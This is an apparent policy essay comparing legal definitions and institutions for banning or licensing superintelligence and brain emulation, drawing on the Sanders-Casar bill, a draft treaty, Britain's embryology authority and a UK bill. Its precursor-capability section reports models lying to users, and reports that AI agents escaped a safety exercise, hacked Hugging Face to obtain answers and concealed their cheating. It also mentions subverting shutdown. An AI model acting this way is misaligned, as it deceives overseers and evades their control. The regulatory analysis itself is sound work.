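In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled an American bill that defines the AI it would ban mainly by capabilities. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), gives two definitions of superintelligence, and the bill would make it illegal to develop or deploy a system that meets either. The first, another definition by outcome, covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the American government. The second covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

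The word "match" greatly broadens the summary's definition of superintelligence. The term usually means systems that exceed human ability, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as covering those systems. A system that only matches people would normally count as AGI, provided it matches them at all or nearly all mental tasks. The summary requires only "a broad range" of tasks, so its definition of superintelligence is easier to meet than the usual definition of AGI.

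Today's leading models may already meet this definition. They write software, find weaknesses in ciphers and solve hard exam problems at least as well as many trained people. The definition doesn't require a model to match people at everything, so a company's model could meet it while still being worse than people at plenty of other work. The summary also doesn't specify whether "human" means an average adult or an expert in each field.

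Two earlier Senate bills cover only more capable systems. The text of S. 2604 on Congress.wiki defines AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence at most cognitive tasks. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a programme to assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match people in most domains and perhaps modify themselves to escape control. S. 2604 would only set up a committee to study AGI and report to Congress, so a mistake about which systems it covers would mainly waste officials' time. A mistake in S. 2938 would be more serious, because developers could not deploy a covered system without taking part in the programme, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The penalties in the Sanders and Casar bill are harsher still, since a person could go to prison for up to 20 years and the government could dissolve a company. American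 courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to understand, so the bill's definition would probably need much more detail to survive.

The bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to:

- help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
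- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Current models have at least the second of these. Scher and colleagues note that models lie to their users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. Many agents can also edit the programs and instructions that control them, which could count as modifying their own functions. Whether a model helps with weapons depends on what its user already knows, since even a chemistry textbook helps a beginner, and a very capable model may add little to an expert's knowledge.

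Read literally, the precursor rule would outlaw the leading models on the day it took effect. The sponsors probably do not want that, since Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and hoped that AI would bring medical breakthroughs. Their summary may allow a company to keep a model after repairing it, because a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. But Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes Sanders's office as saying that the bill would outlaw systems with such abilities. Nobody knows how to reliably remove a model's ability to deceive, so requiring companies to repair their models could amount to a ban anyway.

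Better wording could fix some of this. The sponsors could set a score on a named test, or require systematic deception rather than a single lie. But a company could still break a capability rule by accident and learn of it only once the forbidden system was running, because nobody can confidently predict what an AI will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues reject capability limits because of this unpredictability, though they would otherwise prefer them. Testing a model repeatedly during training would give some warning, provided that it doesn't hide what it can do.

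### Quantities

The draft treaty therefore limits training compute, which officials can estimate before training starts. It bans training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (the Strict Threshold) and requires approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (the Monitored Threshold). Under Article IV, American and Chinese inspectors must both be present at the site and approve these runs in writing. The developer must report all of its code and data in advance, along with an estimate of the total FLOP.

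The draft sets a separate limit for existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and had published many of them. Nobody can recall the published copies, so the draft lets people use them but forbids training them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

Scher and colleagues chose 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP because it was slightly below what the best models of August 2025 used, and they did not think models trained with that much computation were dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. They chose 10<sup>22</sup> partly so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident. The draft allows people to keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At half their maximum speed in a low-precision format, these chips perform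 about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second. They would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 7.3 days and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years.

These numbers make the rule much clearer than "a broad range of tasks", but they measure the size of a project rather than its danger. A very large weather model could exceed the limit without being able to plan anything. The draft therefore lets its technical body exempt medicine, self-driving vehicles and other work that its director considers safe, which makes the rule depend on official judgement again. A discovery could also make a small training run dangerous, so the thresholds would go out of date. The limits count only the computing power used in training, although a model can also become more capable when its owner gives it more computing power to produce each answer.

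Developers could also split up a project. Article II's definition of a training run does not specify whether successive runs on one model count together. If they don't, a developer could use almost 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a hundred runs of just under 10<sup>22</sup> each, without ever asking for approval. On 16 chips this would take the same two years, so the limit on unmonitored chips makes this method slow. But the treaty should still add the runs together, since splitting is a known way to evade a threshold, and tax authorities and banks have dealt with split payments for decades.

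### Lists of techniques

Lawmakers can also name the methods they forbid or allow. The 1994 American ban on assault weapons named particular guns and listed features such as bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed some of the features and went on selling similar rifles. A list of forbidden AI techniques would fail in the same way but faster, because a programmer can change an algorithm more easily than a factory can redesign a gun.

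Scher and colleagues propose a list of permitted techniques instead of forbidden ones. Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains. A new method is therefore illegal at that scale until officials approve it, even if nobody foresaw it. The drawback is that new safety methods are illegal until approved too. The rule's effect also depends on how the list describes each technique. An entry as broad as "neural networks trained by gradient descent" would allow almost every advance of the past decade, while an entry that specified the exact code would stop engineers from fixing a bug. The draft reduces this second problem by letting officials approve small changes to a run in advance.

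Even a good whitelist can miss an invention when someone first makes it. The largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train, less than 1/400 of the Monitored Threshold, so inspectors would not have looked at it. They could have stopped people from scaling up the transformer, but by then the idea would have been public.

### Purposes

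The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, defines what it forbids mainly by purpose. Its members may not develop, make or keep toxic chemicals or their ingredients unless they intend them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research, medicine, defence against chemical weapons or law enforcement. The types and amounts must also fit that purpose. A water company may store tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army that puts the same chlorine into shells has made a chemical weapon.

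The convention also lists particular chemicals, which its inspectors watch more closely, but the ban applies to unlisted chemicals too. The Novichok nerve agents were not listed when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, and members added them only in 2019. The convention had already banned them as weapons, but a law that covered only listed chemicals would have left them legal for more than twenty years.

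In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, TsviBT considers making it illegal to write an AGI, to pay someone whose job description mentions making one, or to conspire to make one. TsviBT, who admits to knowing very little about policy, points out that courts already judge intentions. A killing is murder only if the killer had a certain state of mind, and the authorities would presumably close a company founded to build an atomic bomb even if it had not yet obtained any uranium. Even a ban that people could evade would slow the work, because most researchers want to publish and be well regarded.

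A purpose rule would be easy to apply at first, since several AI companies openly say they want to build superintelligence, though they would presumably stop saying so. TsviBT expects the definition to be hard to apply to a company that claims to be building a general-purpose scientific tool with no goals of its own. The lawyer's post agrees that courts can handle vague definitions, but only because society survives their mistakes. It compares this to multinationals that arrange their affairs to stay just within tax law and perhaps avoid 80% (an illustrative figure) of what the law was meant to achieve. The post also assumes that an AGI ban would punish companies mainly with fines, as the European Union's AI Act does, but the prison terms in the Sanders and Casar bill would make executives more careful.

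Chemicals are also easier to regulate than AI in two ways. First, nobody makes a tonne of nerve agent by accident, whereas Scher and colleagues fear that a developer could create a superintelligence unintentionally. Second, an inspector can often infer a chemical's purpose from its quantity. A roughly similar check for AI is whether the computing power fits the declared purpose. Officials would have reason to question a firm that wanted 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train a system for sorting invoices, but a general-purpose assistant and a step toward superintelligence may need the same amount.

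### Article VIII

Limits on training do not reach someone who invents a better algorithm on a small computer. Article VIII of the draft treaty is meant to, and it combines most of the approaches above. It restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues give four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically cut the computing it needs
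- methods for training across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or for evading the training limits
- advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chip design and chip manufacturing have little to do with how clever an AI is. Scher and colleagues include design because efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. They include manufacturing because a simpler process could let someone make chips that nobody tracks. These restrictions could affect a lot of ordinary engineering, since a better way of making memory for AI chips may also improve memory for phones.

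Article VIII exempts, and even encourages, research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate models and specialised robots, as long as it does not advance general abilities. But the exemption depends on how widely a result will apply, and researchers often don't know that. The transformer would probably have qualified as research on translation. Similarly, a hospital team studying tumour scans might find a way to train any neural network at half the cost. It is unclear whether a halving counts as "dramatic". At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite, it equals about seven and a half months of ordinary progress.

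Safety research has no such exemption. Most of it would not need one, because studying how an existing model works does not usually make the model more capable. But some safety methods do make models more capable. Developers first used human ratings to make language models follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, and the same method made the models far more useful. Under Article VIII, officials could reasonably have classed this method as a better way to train general-purpose AI.

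The article's list mentions only training, but the notes that follow the article would also restrict improvements to the algorithms that a finished model uses to answer questions. It is therefore unclear whether a new way of wording requests that makes a model reason much better would be restricted. The notes would also allow restrictions on other routes to AI, including brain-inspired AI, older rule-based AI and connectomics (the mapping of brains), if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence.

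Restricted research would be either controlled or prohibited. Officials would only monitor controlled research, but governments would have to forbid anyone even to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. The ban covers so many kinds of help because a company in one country might hire someone in another to operate chips in a third. The article leaves it to the technical body's Research Controls division, which has a representative from each member country, to decide later which research belongs in each category. Researchers could ask the division where the line is, and ask it to move the line.

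The division's power to move the boundary makes the article adaptable but hard to rely on. If waiting would create a security risk, the technical body's Director-General can change the boundary immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. A scientist could start a lawful project in March, have to stop in April and be free to resume in May. A fair law would at least protect people who stopped when told to, but Article VIII does not mention any such protection.

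Small changes in wording also matter. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version of the same treaty, restricts all research on kinds of computer AI other than machine learning, whether or not they could lead to superintelligence. Its Article VIII also has no general exemption for applications. A student improving a rule-based program for railway timetables would therefore be doing restricted research, though officials might only require monitoring. Scher and colleagues' version is better on this point, because the student's work isn't dangerous enough to justify even the paperwork.

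### A clause on brain emulation

Brain emulation is a useful test of these approaches because lawmakers could still write the rule before anyone needs it. The table applies each approach to emulation. The quantity and listing approaches can each work in more than one way.

| Approach | Possible clause: "No one may ..." | Ordinary research it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | create an emulation that could overpower humanity | None that anyone could identify | Nearly everything, until it was too late |
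| Capability | run a brain model that matches an adult at most mental tasks | None today | A human emulation that is still confused |
| Quantity (neurons) | run a model with more than a billion neurons | Coarse simulations of the whole human brain | An emulation compressed into fewer units |
| Quantity (scan resolution) | image human brain tissue in detail finer than 50 nanometres | Microscope studies of tissue from brain surgery | Models built from maps already published |
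| List (species) | model a human brain | Simulations of Parkinson's disease | A mouse emulation with an enlarged cortex |
| List (identifiable people) | run a model of an identifiable person's brain | Models of one patient's epilepsy | A generic emulation built from many brains |
| Purpose | do research that aims to emulate a human brain | Mapping, if the grant application mentions emulation | The same mapping, if the application mentions only disease |

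The scan rule would do the most damage to medicine. The largest human sample mapped so far, the cubic millimetre described earlier, came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Lawmakers could spare such work by limiting only large volumes, but laboratories could then scan separate blocks and combine the files. Lawmakers would also have to define resolution carefully, because laboratories can swell tissue before scanning it. If the tissue swells to ten times its width, a microscope that can separate points 300 nanometres apart shows details of 30 nanometres in the original tissue.

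A rule about identifiable people could cover medical research. Doctors in France have tested computer models of individual patients' brains to help plan epilepsy surgery. Those models represent whole regions of the brain rather than single neurons, and nobody thinks they are uploads. The rule would also miss the first real emulations if, as Schons expects, researchers build them from the pooled data of many brains. It would be more useful as a privacy law that requires the person's consent.

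A combination works better than any of these alone:

> No one may, without a licence, run a computer model of more than one billion neurons whose connections come mainly from mammal brain images that show individual synapses, or run a program derived from such a model.

This clause would not restrict any present neuroscience. The Fudan University model has 86 billion neurons, but its makers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan that cannot show synapses. The models of flies are too small, and so would be a mouse emulation, with about 70 million neurons. The epilepsy models do not represent neurons at all. Laboratories could scan any amount of tissue. Emma, the emulation in Bradley and Saad's story, would need a licence from the day her makers switched her on, however confused she was. A mouse emulation would also need one if someone enlarged its cortex enough to bring the total above a billion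 neurons.

The billion-neuron limit is a judgement about where to start worrying. It would leave out a marmoset, a small monkey with roughly 600 million neurons, and anyone whose main concern is suffering might want a limit low enough to include mice. The word "mainly" would cause arguments if researchers mapped a small sample and used statistics to fill in the rest. The last phrase is necessary because a compressed upload might have no recognisable neurons, but a court would have to decide how much a program can change before it stops being derived from the original. The clause also does not cover someone who learns how the cortex works and uses that knowledge to build an ordinary AI, which would be a matter for Article VIII.

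### Would the AI texts already cover an upload?

Scher and colleagues define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that acts in the world. They concede that this definition may cover even spellcheckers, so it certainly covers uploads. But one upload thinking at human speed could no more destroy humanity than the original person could, so it would not be a superintelligence, though thousands of fast copies might be.

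The training limits could unintentionally cover uploads. The draft defines training as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters by a search or learning method. Adjusting a brain model until its neurons fire as the animal's did would clearly count. An upload that learns also changes the strengths of its own synapses, so inspectors could argue that it is training for as long as it runs. An earlier estimate put a detailed upload at 20,000 H100 chips, and a compressed one at 15 chips performing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second in total. At the same rate per chip, the detailed upload would use about 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second and, on that reading, pass the Strict Threshold in about nine days. The compressed one would reach the Monitored Threshold after 116 days and the Strict Threshold after 32 years. It would also be just small enough to run outside a monitored facility.

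If inspectors did not count an upload's ordinary learning as training, the draft would hardly cover running an existing upload. Article VIII also does not clearly restrict the brain mapping that comes first, since its notes mention connectomics only as something officials might add. The parallel version would probably restrict emulation research from the start, because it would count as a kind of AI other than machine learning.

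The American bill would have a very different effect if an upload counts as artificial intelligence. A faithful upload matches human performance by design, so it would be a superintelligence under Sanders and Casar's first definition, even if the original person was ordinary. It could also deceive people, as most adults can. Whether an upload counts as AI is uncertain. An American law from 2020 defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. If the bill used that wording, a lawyer could argue that an upload isn't AI because it has objectives of its own.

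The sponsors clearly weren't thinking about uploads. Their new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which could include an upload that thinks as well as a human being. If the upload is conscious, destroying it would be close to an execution. Lawmakers could prevent this by excluding emulations from the definition of AI and covering them in a separate clause, which would require a licence to run one and allow officials to pause an illegal emulation but not delete it.

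## Which national institution should decide what is allowed?

If scientists need a licence to run a large brain model, someone has to issue the licences, tell scientists whether their plans are legal, and revise the rules as the science changes. Countries have given these jobs to five kinds of institution, often using several at once.

| Form | Who decides | How fast the rules can change | Whom it reaches | Who might capture it |
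|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal statute | Legislators, then prosecutors and courts | Usually years | Everyone in the country | Whoever has the legislators' ear when they write it |
| Licensing authority | Appointed members, within limits in the statute | Weeks or months | Everyone who wants to do the licensed work | The licence holders, or the minister who appoints the members |
| Conditions on public funding | Whoever controls the grants | Days or months | Only people who take the money | The government of the day |
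| Local review committee | Mostly colleagues of the applicant | Days or weeks | One institution's staff | The institution |
| Self-regulation | A professional society or a group of companies | Weeks or months | Members who choose to comply | Its most powerful members |

A criminal statute covers even a hobbyist with no employer or grant. But courts apply it one case at a time, usually after the event, and a scientist can't normally ask a judge in advance whether an experiment is legal. Criminal law therefore works best for acts that are easy to recognise, such as placing a cloned embryo in a woman.

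A president can quickly change the conditions on federal research funding, but the next president can reverse them just as quickly. In August 2001 George W. Bush limited federal money for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Private work stayed legal, California's voters approved $3 billion of state money in 2004, and Barack Obama lifted the limit in 2009. Conditions on research grants would barely affect the leading AI companies, which get their money from investors and customers, although the government could refuse to buy from companies that broke its rules. Grant conditions would have more effect on brain mapping, which depends much more on grants.

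Local committees know the work and can answer quickly, but their members often work for the institution whose projects they judge, or depend on its fees. In 2009 congressional investigators made up a surgical gel and a company to sell it, then asked three commercial review boards to approve a trial on patients. Two refused, and the third approved it unanimously. An AI company's internal safety committee would face more pressure to approve than those boards did, because rejecting a project could cost the company billions.

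Self-regulation is strongest where a profession controls who may practise. A doctor who loses a medical licence cannot legally treat patients, but nobody needs a licence to write AI software. Some AI companies have promised restraint anyway. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes promises by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to pause or stop development if their safeguards fell behind, and complains that none has taken meaningful steps to keep them. Each company largely judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, which makes the complaint hard to prove and the promises weak as regulation. Casar told reporters, according to Roll Call, that no other industry works by voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. British embryo research relied on a similar arrangement for six years, and it grew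 into the fullest working model of a research licensing authority.

### Britain's embryology authority

The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should allow. In 1984 the committee recommended permitting licensed research on human embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation. Many politicians wanted to ban such research. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have done so, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time.

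That year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected laboratories and approved projects but had no legal power. Researchers had a strong reason to cooperate, since a scandal might have brought the ban back. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, and a statutory body, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), took over in August 1991.

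A laboratory applying for a research licence names one person who will be legally responsible for the work. It gets approval from an ethics committee and explains to the HFEA what it will do and why it needs human embryos. Outside experts review the proposal and inspectors visit the laboratory. A licence committee then decides whether the project is necessary or desirable for one of the purposes in the Act, such as treating infertility or understanding miscarriage, and whether it needs to use embryos. A licence covers one project at named premises for up to three years. Applicants who are refused can ask for the decision to be reconsidered, and then appeal to a court on a point of law.

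The Act limits who can sit on the HFEA to reduce the risk of capture. The chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and fewer than half of the other members can come from those fields. Capture is still possible because lay members learn most of what they know about the science from scientists, and much of the HFEA's income comes from clinics' fees.

The authority can deal with new techniques without waiting for Parliament. In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist in London, applied to edit genes in donated embryos to learn how they develop in their first week. The HFEA announced its approval the following February, on condition that an ethics committee also agreed. Niakan could not have obtained permission to start a pregnancy with those embryos, because the Act puts certain acts beyond the reach of any licence:

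- keeping a human embryo past the 14-day limit
- placing a human embryo in an animal
- placing an animal embryo in a woman
- placing a genetically edited or cloned embryo in a woman

These crimes carry up to ten years in prison, while doing licensable research without a licence carries up to two. Parliament left itself one narrow way to make exceptions, which it used in 2015 when it voted to let clinics replace an embryo's faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, with a donor's. The HFEA licenses the clinics and approves each patient separately. Parliament therefore decides a few fundamental questions and leaves the rest to the HFEA.

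### The 14-day limit

The law forbids anyone to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak, a groove that marks the future body's axis, if that comes first, as Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) explains. Until about then an embryo can still split into twins, so the Warnock committee treated the streak as the start of an individual's development. Warnock admitted that the exact number was arbitrary, though not chosen at random. She wanted a rule that inspectors could enforce, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her explanation: "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records."

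For most of its history, the 14-day limit had no practical effect because no one could keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than about a week. Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, calls it "a truly academic issue" for those years. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos growing for 12 or 13 days, then stopped because of the limit. It has therefore been a practical constraint for only about ten of its 36 years in British law. No British laboratory is known to have broken it in that time.

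Researchers have pressed to change the 14-day limit instead. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of forbidden work. At a 2024 conference of PET, a British fertility and genetics charity, the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced that the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended 30 days, which would let researchers study the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Under the council's proposal, each project beyond 14 days would have its own limit, which the applicant would have to justify and the HFEA could enforce as a condition of the licence.

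The proposal drew mixed reactions in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. The biologist Norah Fogarty praised the council for consulting the public, including 110 people at a citizens' summit. The ethicist Anna Smajdor replied that the public had heard about the benefits from the scientists who stood to gain. She questioned whether the limit had ever been a moral constraint, since scientists began calling for an extension when it first seemed likely to restrict their work.

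Smajdor's point is a warning for anyone who sets a limit on AI above what developers can currently reach. Such a limit is easy to enact but harder to keep once powerful people want to cross it. The embryo limit has survived so far. The HFEA came round to the researchers' view in 2024 but could not act on it because, as Thompson acknowledges, only government and Parliament can change the law. If the HFEA could set the limit itself, British scientists would probably already be growing embryos for 28 days. People who support the extension will see Parliament's control as a drawback. But if crossing a limit might be catastrophic, the limit is safer in a statute than in a regulator's rules.

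The reason for choosing a new limit also matters. Warnock's committee based its limit on a stage of embryo development. Greely would base it mainly on scientific need, allowing research through the first four or five weeks because miscarried or aborted embryos of that age are very hard to obtain. Older tissue is easier to get, so this approach has a natural stopping point. A limit on AI training based on developers' needs would not, because developers could always use a larger training run.

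### Embryos that Parliament did not foresee

The 1990 Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", which made sense until scientists cloned Dolly the sheep without fertilisation. In November 2001 a judge agreed with an anti-abortion group that cloned embryos were therefore outside the Act and the HFEA's control. Parliament passed its separate ban on reproductive cloning within three weeks. In 2003 Britain's highest court decided that the Act had covered cloned embryos all along, since Parliament would plainly have wanted it to. The episode shows that lawmakers can respond quickly when the practice they are banning is simple and hardly anyone defends it.

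Stem-cell-based embryo models are a harder case. Researchers get stem cells to form a structure resembling an embryo, without an egg or sperm. In 2023 a team in Israel made a model that looked much like a 14-day human embryo. Lawyers generally think the British Act does not cover such models. If so, the licence requirement, the 14-day limit and the offence of placing a forbidden embryo in a woman would not apply to them. Yet a sufficiently accurate model might develop just as an embryo does.

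British scientists and PET filled part of the gap with a voluntary code in 2024. It forbids placing an embryo model in a womb and asks each project to set its own time limit, but ignoring it is not punishable by prison. The ethics were still unsettled in September 2026, when *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) presented a framework proposed by the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues. PoliticsHome notes that Parliament has updated the Act only once in about 35 years.

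Brain emulation would raise much the same problem for a law on AI. Researchers can use embryo models to reach a regulated result by an unregulated route, just as the company in Bradley and Saad's story approached AGI through brain scans. An authority could respond sooner than Parliament if the statute let it bring new methods under the law until Parliament voted on them. The HFEA has no general power to do this.

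### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

Sanders and Casar would give the job to a new cabinet-level department in the United States. Companies would submit plans to it before developing advanced AI and would need its final approval before releasing a system to the public. Stan (2026) adds in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department. A board of AI experts would give independent scientific advice but would not make the decisions. The department would monitor advanced systems for as long as they exist and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

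The power to destroy a system would be the hardest of these to use. A company that had spent billions on a system would dispute that it was superintelligent, and testing it might be dangerous. The department would need to keep the system switched off while a court heard a quick appeal. Stan says the bill's definition covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, not those that only match them, which should leave slightly less room for dispute than the sponsors' first summary.

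While the department is being set up, the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more. That limit is ten times the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and about three times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. If algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, in two years developers could do with 10<sup>25</sup> operations what takes about nine times as many today. The department could lower the limit once it exists, but Congress should name an existing agency that can lower it during the pause.

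The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The Department of Homeland Security opened within a few months of its 2002 founding law, but mainly by absorbing existing agencies. An AI department would have to hire many of its specialists from companies that can pay them far more. Congress could also prolong the pause by underfunding the department, and a president could shorten it by quickly filling the department with people who would write weak rules.

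Putting the department in the cabinet would give it influence, but the president could fire its head. Roll Call reports that in the week of the bill's launch, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Had the department existed, his own secretary would have had to forbid the technology he wanted America to build first. An independent commission might resist presidential pressure better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has five members with staggered terms, no more than three of them from one party. But even that protection is limited, since Trump dismissed one of its members in June 2025.

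Congress could also use an existing department. S. 2938, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would place its evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has experience with secrets and supercomputers. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent oversight, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*. Evaluation would start sooner under this approach, but the hardest decisions, about permanent oversight, would be postponed.

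Forkast reports that all G20 members endorsed principles advising against a new AI regulator the day before Sanders and Casar announced their bill. The principles favour existing rules for each sector. That approach is sensible for a program that reads X-rays, because medical regulators already understand the harm a wrong diagnosis can do. It doesn't help much with a general-purpose model during training, before it belongs to any sector.

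The bill had no number when its sponsors announced it on 23 September 2026. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. Daniel Castro, who leads a technology think tank, argued in a statement from ITIF (2026) that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

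Castro's objection applies more to the pause than to the permanent ban, because many medical benefits could come from systems well short of superintelligence. How much harm the pause would do depends on how long the department takes to approve its first system. Congress could limit that harm by setting deadlines for decisions, as long as a missed deadline did not count as approval.

### The British bill to ban superintelligence

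Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced a British bill on 8 September 2026 that would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI had written a draft with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Unlike the American bill, the draft creates neither a new regulator nor a licence.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. It also restricts three kinds of precursor. The first is resources, initially computing power. The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for policing, would decide which suppliers must keep a register of their customers and report how much computing power each large customer uses.

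The draft also covers an AI's ability to break into computer systems, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these abilities, such as filtering training data. Finally, the draft forbids automating AI research to a substantial extent. This would affect the leading companies immediately, since AI already does a growing share of their research. But the ban applies only if no person has approved the work before each important stage, so a company might comply by having someone sign off on every plan, perhaps without reading it closely.

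The Home Secretary would have wide powers to change the rules. Adding a skill or a forbidden research aim would need a vote in Parliament, but most other regulations would stand unless Parliament objected. The minister could suspend work that seemed likely to break the law, or give an emergency order to a developer who had broken no rule. These orders would last up to six months and could be renewed, with reasons given to Parliament. The minister would also have to publish the evidence for the required precautions and review it at least every six months, which is a better safeguard against outdated rules than the embryology Act has.

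Individuals who developed superintelligence, or deliberately helped to, would face up to life in prison. Companies would face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Deliberately making an AI much better at one of the four skills would count as helping. A security firm that trained a model to break into its clients' networks unaided, so that they could fix the holes, might therefore be committing this crime. Under the draft, it could not argue in its defence that the work was meant to bring benefits. An authority like the HFEA could license the firm and monitor what it did with the model, but the Home Secretary would have no power to do either.

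This rigidity has an advantage, because companies can't lobby for licences if the law offers none. The main prohibitions would also bind the government, so ministers could not secretly build what they had banned. But one politician, the Home Secretary, would write the precautions, choose which suppliers to monitor and order the suspensions. The Home Secretary could delegate enforcement to a public authority but would remain responsible for it. Six days after introducing his bill, Sobel called for a single AI regulator with the power to enforce its rules. He did so as chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which was publishing a wider report on AI (the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026)). Giving that regulator the powers in ControlAI's draft would answer much of this criticism.

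More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek a treaty while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government refused, and that the bill's next debate was set for 13 November. Sobel had introduced the bill through a procedure that lets an ordinary member make a short speech for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without government help. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) also considered the bill unlikely to become law, but found that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security.

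### One authority for AGI and emulation, or two?

A combined authority's remit would need to cover any software able to match people at most mental tasks, whatever method produced it. Otherwise a company could repeat the manoeuvre in Bradley and Saad's story. The statute should fix the outer limits, such as a maximum size for training runs and a ban on running human emulations without a licence. The authority could then set a stricter limit for each project, as the Nuffield Council proposes for embryos.

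The institution would also need staff who understand both AI and brain emulation. Inspectors would examine chips, code and training records at AI companies, and might examine tissue samples, brain images and the treatment of laboratory animals at emulation projects. The institution's governing members should mostly be people with no stake in either field. Most people who understand frontier AI have worked for the companies that build it or owned shares in them, so specialists should advise and leave the voting to lay members.

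The strongest reason for a single authority is that someone would need to act when a discovery in one field applied to the other, and two bodies might each assume that the other was dealing with it. If a laboratory mapping the mouse cortex worked out how the cortex learns, the authority would have to decide within days, before the laboratory published the finding, whether to treat it as AI research. The authority could have the power to delay publication for thirty days, but need a court's approval for any longer delay.

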